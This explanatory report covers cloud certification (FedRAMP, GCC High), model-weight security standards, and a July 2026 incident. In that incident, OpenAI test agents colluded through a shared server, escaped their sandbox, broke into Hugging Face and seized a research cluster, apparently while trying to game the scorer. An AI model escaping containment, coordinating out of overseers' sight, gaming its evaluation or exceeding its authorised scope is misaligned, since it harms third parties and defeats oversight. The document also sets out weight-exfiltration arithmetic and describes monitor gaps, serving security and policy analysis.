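In a cover report attached to the package, FedRAMP described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. It told agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. An official who followed this advice would learn about doubts that a buyer looking only at the public listing would probably miss.

| Where | What it conveys | Who can see it |
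|---|---|---|
| Assessors' private comments, 2020 | Difficulty getting information, on a former reviewer's account | FedRAMP's reviewers |
| Final team's summary, 2024 | Lack of confidence in assessing overall security | FedRAMP; Microsoft says it never received this feedback |
| Cover report | Deficiencies and unknown risks | Agency officials who open the package |
| Marketplace status and profile | Certified, Class D (High), four authorisations | Anyone |
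| Microsoft's notice to contractors | Authorised by FedRAMP since 26 December 2024 | Anyone |

The marketplace label is especially misleading for GCC High. FedRAMP lists it in Class D, the highest label for supplying information, even though FedRAMP's own reviewers complained that Microsoft had supplied too little. FedRAMP presumably converted its old High certifications to Class D without reopening each case.

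Certification also gave defence contractors one less reason to ask for the evidence. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, explained that under a Pentagon memorandum, assessors would ask contractors for evidence about any cloud service that FedRAMP had not authorised. An April 2025 update announced that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High. Contractors can still request the evidence from Microsoft, but their assessors no longer have that reason to insist on seeing it.

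Microsoft's marketing had blurred such distinctions before. *Office 365 Government GCC is now FedRAMP High* (Veney, 2020) announced only that GCC had an assessor's report at the High level. In 2025, ProPublica still described FedRAMP's approval of GCC as covering moderate-impact information.

Later users also inherited gaps that the review had missed. The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. But Microsoft used engineers based in China to service GCC High, and the written security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but a Justice employee told ProPublica that officials learned of the practice from the outlet's 2025 reporting. Even if Microsoft is right, an agency reading the file years later wouldn't have learned about the engineers from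 it.

Encryption diagrams might not have revealed this gap in access control. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) described a similar arrangement for military systems, in which engineers in China told American "escorts" what to do. An engineer who helped develop the arrangement said the escorts wouldn't recognise a harmful script if it had an innocent name. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

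### What the 2026 rules change

FedRAMP 20x doesn't require a sponsor, which should make cases like GCC High less common because a provider doesn't have to begin with a customer that already depends on it. But agencies can still adopt a service early under their own authorizations to operate (ATOs), and FedRAMP still lists some Rev5 services as "in process".

Faster reviews also leave less time for dependence to build up. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) reported Waterman's statement that FedRAMP had more than 80 staff at the end of 2024 but fewer than 20 working on assessments. After he moved people to final assessments, FedRAMP cleared its backlog within six months and cut the average review from a year to under 30 days. But it now has about two dozen employees, and people who have worked there told ProPublica that it has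 become little more than a rubber stamp. Three full-time reviewers could complete GCC High's 480 hours of review in four weeks, but FedRAMP can't spare three people for each of many services at once.

The new emphasis on fixing vulnerabilities responds to what the 2024 team found. Waterman has said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies reply that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. It will be hard to remove a company that misses its deadlines if many agencies depend on it, because removal would disrupt their work as much as rejecting GCC High would have in 2024.

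Automated evidence might also help with encryption. Unlike a diagram, a script could test thousands of connections every day, but someone would still need to know which connections exist.

The provider still hires its assessor, and many agencies still lack the staff to study a package. Prosecution doesn't make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies and hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty, and the department didn't charge Accenture. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case over GCC High. The government knew information was missing when it certified the service, so the missing diagrams alone would be a poor basis for a fraud case.

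### AI companies on large clouds

ProPublica's investigation concerns office software and doesn't identify any AI model running on GCC High. An AI developer would more likely rent servers on a platform such as Azure Government, which has its own FedRAMP certification. Microsoft listed more than 140 Azure services under that certification. The doubts about GCC High aren't evidence that those services have weak security.

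But the developer would have the same difficulty if a large cloud's certificate came with reservations. For example, if the developer used the cloud's key service to protect its model weights, and FedRAMP had never reviewed that service, the developer would inherit unreviewed controls. It should ask which services the reviewers examined in detail, whether FedRAMP attached conditions or a cover report, and where the weights and prompts travel unencrypted. Its customers should ask to see the answers, since the developer's own certificate may not include them.

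Agencies can also become dependent on the AI service. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the government's recent deals for AI tools at "government-friendly pricing" with Microsoft's offer of free security upgrades after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. A cheap pilot makes it easy to start using a model before anyone has studied its hosting environment closely. A chatbot for drafting text is probably easier to replace than a department's email, but an agent connected to case files and payment systems may not be. An agency can make it easier to switch providers by running some of the same work on another provider's model during the pilot.

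## Protecting model weights: Anthropic's ASL-3 and the RAND security levels

Cloud certification mainly protects customers who send data to a service. FedRAMP assesses the systems that handle federal customer data, so it covers the weights on the live servers but can miss copies elsewhere, any one of which would be enough for a thief. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI developers, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected them to confine weights to data centres over time.

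Even when the weights are in scope, an assessor focused on customer data looks for different failures from those that would expose the weights. Controls on customer data mostly stop one customer from reading another's files and limit employees to the records they need. The weights are a single asset belonging to the developer, whose researchers have to work with them every day. They also attract stronger attackers. A criminal who wants medical files can leave a well-defended insurer for another, but an intelligence service that wants a particular model has to get it from the developer or one of the few companies that host it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights from top attackers as "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

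Stolen weights are also much harder to contain than stolen access. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used models outside their assigned work and had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It could do this because the weights were still on machines it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model, removed its safeguards and passed it on.

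### RAND's five levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strength of attacker that a system can withstand, so a company can't reach SL3 just by buying particular products.

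The definitions in the table follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The measures are examples. Those for SL2 and SL3 come from Anthropic's roughly comparable standards, and those for SL5 come from *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which described RAND's scheme shortly before RAND published its final report.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Typical measures |
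|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software updates, good passwords, encrypted disks |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Security keys, a limited set of approved places to store weights, outside audits such as SOC 2 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by two people, lists of permitted software, monitoring of everyone who touches the weights |
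| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions | Limits on outbound data that make secret copying take days or years |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | Weights kept on an isolated network and used only inside a secure government-style facility, with every hardware component vetted |

RAND words SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while at SL5 the claim that it can stop them only has to be plausible.

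A security level applies to all copies of a model's weights taken together. If a developer keeps one copy in a vault that would satisfy SL4 and another on a laptop that would satisfy SL2, the model is protected only at SL2, because a thief will target the laptop.

The measures needed for a level also change as attackers improve. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal gang can use a model to find new software flaws, controls that were enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough. RAND's definitions allow for this because they refer to attackers, but a company that treated the 2024 benchmarks as a permanent checklist would gradually fall to a lower security level.

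### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which aims to prevent customers from misusing the model, and a security standard, which aims to prevent theft of the weights.

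The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) specifies which attackers the standard covers.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | Yes |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
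| State-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No |
| Insiders working for a foreign state | No |

The sixth row is surprising because it leaves out the people who could most easily take the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3 despite the shared number.

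Anthropic excluded most of these insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it put the standard into effect. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic gives two reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). First, the weapons risk depended on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Second, few employees could steal the weights.

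This reasoning works better for spies than for leakers. A foreign state that obtained the weights would probably keep them to itself, so few other people would gain access. But a single employee who published them would give everyone the model without safeguards at once. Anthropic could reply that very few people with access to the weights would want to do this, which is probably true but hard for outsiders to check.

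The definition is also hard to apply to staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. A technician who can open a server has access to a system that processes weights, even if he isn't authorised to access the weights themselves. Read literally, the definition makes him a sophisticated insider and so excludes him from the threat model. Readers of the policy have disagreed about whether Anthropic meant this. An assessor would need to settle the question first, because it determines whether the threat model covers data centre technicians.

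### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic says that ASL-3 involves more than 100 security controls, and that many of them follow established practice elsewhere. The one it considers more unusual is a limit on outbound data, which uses the size of the weights against the thief. The time needed to copy them out is

time = size of the copy ÷ permitted rate.

A thief could copy a hypothetical one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in about 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about nine days, which would give the security team time to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, would need a little over two days.

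A machine that serves customers has to send replies, so its limit on outbound data can't be zero, but it can be low because text is small. A site that sends out 50,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs only 2.4 megabits per second. A thief who took over the site and disguised the weights as replies would need 39 days even if he replaced every reply, and customers would complain long before that. If he used only 1% of the traffic to avoid notice, he would need more than ten years. The protection weakens as the service grows. At 100 times the traffic, 1% would be enough to get the model out in 39 days.

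*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to move a developer from SL3 towards SL4 by increasing the time needed to copy weights secretly "from minutes and hours to days and years". As the title indicates, the method is to verify inference. If a separate system checks that replies are what the model would produce, a thief has much less room to hide other data in them.

Anthropic called its network limits "preliminary" in 2025. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected copying very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. Anthropic also benefited from setting the limits because doing so forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking Microsoft for similar information about GCC High. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so they must be combined with physical security.

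### Approval by two people

Under ASL-3, an Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person has to approve the request when the employee makes it, and the permission expires automatically.

An attacker who has taken over one researcher's laptop therefore also needs her key and her colleague's approval. But he could wait until she makes a genuine request and use her session before it expires, so a short time limit is important. The approver also has to read each request, and may stop doing so if researchers make dozens of reasonable-looking requests a day. An auditor could look for this by checking how many requests approvers refuse, how quickly they approve the others, and whether the same two colleagues always approve each other's requests.

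This control most affects employees who can request access to the weights, and the security standard excludes them. Anthropic has some protection against these employees but doesn't claim to be highly protected against them.

Inference servers load the weights without human approval, so requiring two people to approve access doesn't protect that route. An intruder could try to change the serving software. To guard against this, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some code changes, cryptographic signatures on changes to sensitive code, and named teams to look after the most important parts. Its laptops run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included fake model weights as bait. Employees have no legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt would be a clear warning sign.

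### Who has checked ASL-3

Anthropic judges for itself whether it meets ASL-3. It says that third parties audited the initial design of the controls and made "important suggestions", but it doesn't name the auditors or publish their findings. In SOC 2 terms, this is closer to a Type I examination than a Type II, because it concerns whether the controls were well designed. ASL-3 also calls for a sample-based audit of whether the controls work in practice, along with tests by well-known outside hackers. Anthropic says it regularly hires such testers and will keep bringing in outsiders to review its risk assessments and the effectiveness of its controls.

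Anthropic also points to its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO certificates. These come from outside audits, but the public can't tell from them whether an auditor tested the limits on outbound traffic or the approvals for access to weights. A customer with the SOC 2 report could look for those controls in it.

Anthropic's security staffing is easier to check against the company's own target. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security work and reported 5.2%. This narrowly meets the target, but the figure includes "security-adjacent roles", which leaves some room for judgement.

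### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to introducing stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version in force from 8 July, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but no longer lists controls for more capable models. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

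Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate most AI research, but says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. Its own plans for models that automate research are less specific about the level of security they would achieve. They call for ambitious research projects on security and comprehensive logs of internal AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour.

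A reasonable argument for this change is that a list of controls written in 2024 might be out of date by 2027, with some controls no longer needed and some necessary ones missing. But the new approach is harder to audit. An outsider can check whether two people approved each request for the weights, whereas two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company has made a "strong argument" that thieves won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe.

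Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. An appendix to the first, from February 2026, lists notable security controls. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review. Reviewers must be independent and know how to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities. The policy doesn't require them to know how to secure a data centre, although Anthropic may divide a report among several experts. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures and expressly does not judge whether the results were good.

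Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that in May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to test how much an air gap (no connection to outside networks) would slow its staff. It had not focused on physical security to match the air gap, but it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. The company also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, which matters more as it builds its own.

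Anthropic's main security goal is to complete most of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027, the latest deadline of any goal on the page. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, when it thinks it plausible that its models could begin to automate the work of large research teams ("as soon as early 2027"). The models that most need SL4 could therefore arrive before those improvements are made.

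### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't mean they endorse it.

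The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that FedRAMP's older route uses. An overlay lists additions and changes to an existing set of controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what would change. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map their requirements in detail to FedRAMP High and to Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US military's baseline for cloud services that hold secret information. Until that mapping is done, nobody can calculate exactly how much more a company with either approval would have to do, but the main additions are clear.

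The biggest addition is the "weight enclave", a small isolated area inside a network that itself has no outside connections. Training, inference and any research that needs direct access to the weights happen there, and only tested and signed code can run. Each enclave must be in a single building and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which should hold even if an intruder takes over the software. Anything too large for that limit leaves on encrypted disks. FedRAMP High is meant for services that agencies can reach over ordinary connections, so the isolation alone would be a major change. IL6 services already run apart from the public internet, so the enclave and its speed limit are the more significant additions for them.

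The draft also sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with more thorough vetting and monitoring at each higher level, and nobody may be alone in the most sensitive areas. Buildings must follow US intelligence rules for rooms that handle secrets, including shielding against equipment that picks up stray radio signals. Links between sites need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Staff must also screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model in training, although according to the draft, nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

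These measures would hinder research. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which normally requires the machines to exchange huge amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the speed limit may make this infeasible. They suggest carrying the training updates between sites on disks once a day, but call the idea speculative.

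The SL5 draft is also mainly about models that a company uses internally, especially to automate its own research. A model on an isolated network can't answer a claims handler's question over the internet. A developer could keep its most dangerous model on that network and sell access to a weaker one, but the draft doesn't explain how to host a public service at SL5.

The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. Under its section on buildings, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits each site. That may be sensible while the standard is new, but a developer that followed the draft completely would still be approving its own sites. The draft also expresses doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

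NIST is working on its own overlays for AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments on an outline for predictive AI by February 2026. NIST says organisations aren't required to use the overlays.

The ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five security levels to these ideas and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Limits on outbound data can't stop an employee from revealing such an idea in a short conversation.

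### How remote attestation works

Isolation is useful only if the machines inside run the expected software. Remote attestation, introduced earlier as part of confidential computing, lets a machine prove that it does before it receives the key to the weights. The process has four steps.

1. **Measurement.** As the server starts, a protected part of the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The software can hash the encrypted weights in the same way, so that the measurement identifies the model too.
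2. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurements with a private key that should never leave it. The signed statement also includes a random number that the key service has just sent, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement, and a one-time public key.
3. **Verification.** The key service uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that a genuine chip signed the statement. It checks the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
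4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the weights, encrypted with the one-time public key.

If an intruder adds one line of code to the serving software to send the weights to their own computer, the software's hash changes and the server gets no key.

However, a hash only identifies a file. If the approved software has a bug that lets customers read each other's conversations, attestation will still succeed because the server is running the approved software. It will also succeed if someone corrupted the model during training, or if the model gives dangerous instructions when a user asks in an unusual way. An administrator who can edit the list of approved versions can add a malicious one, and every later check of that version will succeed.

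Attestation is most useful when combined with an ordinary assessment. An assessor who has studied one version of the software normally can't tell a customer whether the company is still running it a month later. With attestation, the customer can check this every day. The assessor would still have to review each new version, and a company that updates its software weekly would need either many assessments or a good way to limit each one to what has changed.

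Researchers with physical access to servers have also broken the protections of commercial chips and forged attestations, so the method is weaker against attackers with the same access. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers don't design against physical attacks, and that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, so a weakness in that processor can expose the AI chip. Even with sound hardware, an attacker might combine several approved operations to get data out. *AI Security Priorities* proposes special hardware to protect weights where today's protected memory isn't enough.

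Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether replies from its live service came from a specific set of weights. This check could reveal that someone had swapped the model or was hiding data in its replies, but it wouldn't show whether the right model had given a good answer. Anthropic also now signs all its internal traffic of model output, which has caught one rare, harmless error.

### What the EU requires

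The EU's AI Act makes weight security a legal duty for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. The duty applies to the model itself, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping the weights away from customer data.

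The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law behind it, which is mandatory. Its safety and security chapter asks a developer to state which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to choose protections to match. This resembles RAND's approach, but the developer sets its own target. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code.

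The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers about safety, security, independent outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. That set covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 instead links the replies of more than 30 companies to safety and security, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer questions about weights.

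In an interview with the German news agency dpa, published in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Poor security can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with revenue above €500 million.

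A regulator that can demand documents and fine a company for misleading answers has an advantage over a SOC 2 auditor, whom the company can replace. But a request for information still starts with the company's own account of its security. The resulting evidence goes to the Commission, and the process doesn't produce a certificate that a bank or ministry could use when choosing a model.

### Whether anyone certifies weight security

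An accredited certificate needs written requirements, an assessor from outside the company, and another body that checks whether the assessor is competent. None of the schemes described so far has all three for model weights. ISO 27001 comes closest in form, since accredited bodies issue its certificates, but it doesn't set a level of protection for weights. RAND published benchmarks but no system for certifying companies against them. Anthropic itself decides whether it meets ASL-3, and a company's own officer would approve its sites under the draft SL5 Standard. The EU enforces a duty but doesn't issue a certificate.

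Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its whole Risk Reports, but says "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". A company that wanted an outsider to certify the security of its model weights would face much the same problem.

SOC 2 can still give a customer partial assurance that model weights are protected from theft, because companies write their own controls and choose which systems the report covers. A developer could include its research clusters, describe its limits on outbound data and its two-person approval rule, and have the auditor test both over a year. The customer should then ask for a list of every place where the developer keeps a usable copy of the weights, and compare it with the systems in the report.

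## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what a certified environment does not say about the model

The controls in the last section protect a model from people. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published six weeks later with a longer technical report.

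### From a shared server to another company's systems

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent flawed software, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI turns off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most a model can do. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a shared internal server.

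OpenAI later found that agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on this server in May. In the early notes, agents asked for files they needed for a task but couldn't get. By 26 May some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the exploit at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response still didn't know about the message board.

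By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet. They found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts publicly visible online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, together with previously unknown flaws, to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert led it to agents taking over one of its research clusters.

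The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company.

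Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others called it unethical and refused. Only a few models were running, so agents with identical weights probably made opposite choices. A model's behaviour is therefore a matter of how often it acts in a given way, and one well-behaved run is poor evidence about the next.

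OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the training runs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says it has noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. The public must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened when the company missed the early signals described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free API credits, and it admits it kept in mind that a report might deter other companies from inviting investigators. SOC 2 auditors face a stronger version of that pressure.

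### Whether anyone had certified these systems

It is not publicly known whether the sandboxes were within the scope of OpenAI's FedRAMP certification, but they probably were not. FedRAMP's scope rule covers systems likely to handle or affect federal customer data. OpenAI describes a research environment separate from production and says the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its products.

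One reason for doubt is that on 19 July, agents in the research environment obtained tokens for cloud services that manage OpenAI's secrets and identities. If the live ChatGPT service depended on those same cloud services, they could affect federal data and belonged in the certification's scope. OpenAI said that customers' data was unaffected, which suggests that the separation between the research environment and the live service held, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. An agency could look further, because FedRAMP requires a provider to document how information flows through everything in the certified service, and any connection to the research cluster should appear in that documentation.

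If the sandboxes were out of scope, OpenAI's certification stayed accurate throughout the intrusion. An official who read the package on 12 July, while the intrusion was under way, would have found a correct description of the servers that held her agency's conversations.

Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* page calls the Hub, its main platform, "SOC2 Type 2 certified". The company's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* made the same claim, so an auditor had presumably issued a SOC 2 report well before the intrusion. No public source shows which months the latest report covered, or whether it included the servers that the agents entered.

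Even a report that covered those servers could have been favourable and correct, because the agents used flaws that nobody had yet reported. The exposed credentials belonged to users, and a SOC 2 report may well list keeping such credentials secret as the customer's responsibility. Some of Hugging Face's controls evidently worked, since it detected the intrusion itself and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI called.

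Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. A week later, MeriTalk wrote that Hugging Face had contained the activity before it reached that data. But according to OpenAI's August report, an agent had downloaded a private file from a user's account.

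### GPT-5.6 in the government's ChatGPT

The two models in the intrusion were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The internal model did most of the damage.

In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and to federal customers a day later. The model entered the certified service the day before agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. The article's opening dates the government release to "weeks after" the attack, which fits only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where an unnamed source said all staff got the models in late July. OpenAI had probably disclosed its part in the intrusion by then. Agencies needed no new certification because FedRAMP certifies the service, not the model.

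The intrusion is weaker evidence about what agencies got than it may seem, because the GPT-5.6 agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards and without the filters that customers' requests pass through. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to tools).

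OpenAI ran that experiment on its own products and describes the results as preliminary. It reports the size of the fall but not the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how often a customer's agent would misbehave. OpenAI also measured the fall using its own prompt and harness. An agency that builds an agent through the certified API writes its own instructions and chooses its own tools, so it may get much less of the benefit.

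The government had examined this model, though not through FedRAMP. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI postponed the general release in June at the request of federal officials. The Commerce Department cleared the model after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. Those tests finished before the intrusion.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. "This week, our world kind of unequivocally changed," he told a conference in Washington. In the same speech he gave the warning mentioned earlier, that companies unable to fix flaws quickly shouldn't sell to the government. Nextgov/FCW presented the warning as advice to AI developers about securing their tests, but MeriTalk makes clear that he was answering companies that object to FedRAMP's demands for quick fixes.

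Faster repairs would have helped with part of the incident. On 19 July, agents took over a machine at OpenAI through a flaw that was already public. But the agents got into Hugging Face through flaws that had no fix yet, and no repair schedule affects whether a model attacks a company. FedRAMP can measure how long a provider takes to fix a flaw, so it's natural that its director asked for faster repairs.

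On the day of Waterman's speech, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. An auditor could easily test for that ability, but OpenAI already had it in June, when its staff looked at the alert and let the test continue.

Agencies will likely use these models more. In September the GSA announced a 50% discount for governments on ChatGPT model usage, including in FedRAMP environments, with no minimum order.

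### Sorting the questions

A bank or ministry considering a hosted model will have questions about both the environment and the model, and it may not distinguish the two. The table sorts common questions by whether a FedRAMP package or SOC 2 report could contain the answers.

| Question | Could a report answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights is the service running? | Yes | A hash identifies the file, and an assessor can compare it with the approved version |
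| Who may call the model? | Yes | An assessor can list the accounts, keys and permissions and test them |
| What does the service log? | Yes | An assessor can send a request and look for the entry |
| Which networks can an agent reach? | Yes | An assessor can read the network rules and try forbidden connections |
| Do the filters stop misuse? | Partly | An assessor can confirm that a filter is on, but not how it handles requests that nobody has tried |
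| Does the service resist malicious instructions hidden in data? | Partly | An assessor can confirm that documents go through a screen, but not that the model ignores whatever gets past it |
| Are the answers true? | No | No security control compares an answer with the facts |
| Are the answers biased? | No | Someone has to compare many answers against a standard of fairness, which people dispute |
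| Does the model know how to do something dangerous? | No | The knowledge is in the weights, and a hash doesn't reveal it |
| Will the model exceed its authorised scope? | No | Permission records show what an agent may do, not what it will try |
| Does the model act differently under test? | No | Anything an assessor tries may look like a test |
| Does the model have a hidden trigger from its training? | No | The model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger |

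Even a "yes" depends on the assessor's skill. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, so an assessor who tried to reach an outside website from one would have got an error. But the agents reached the internet through the software server, which they had permission to use. A good assessor would therefore ask what each permitted service can reach and have someone attack that service.

Logs have a similar limit. OpenAI had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within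 30 minutes that the alert is false.

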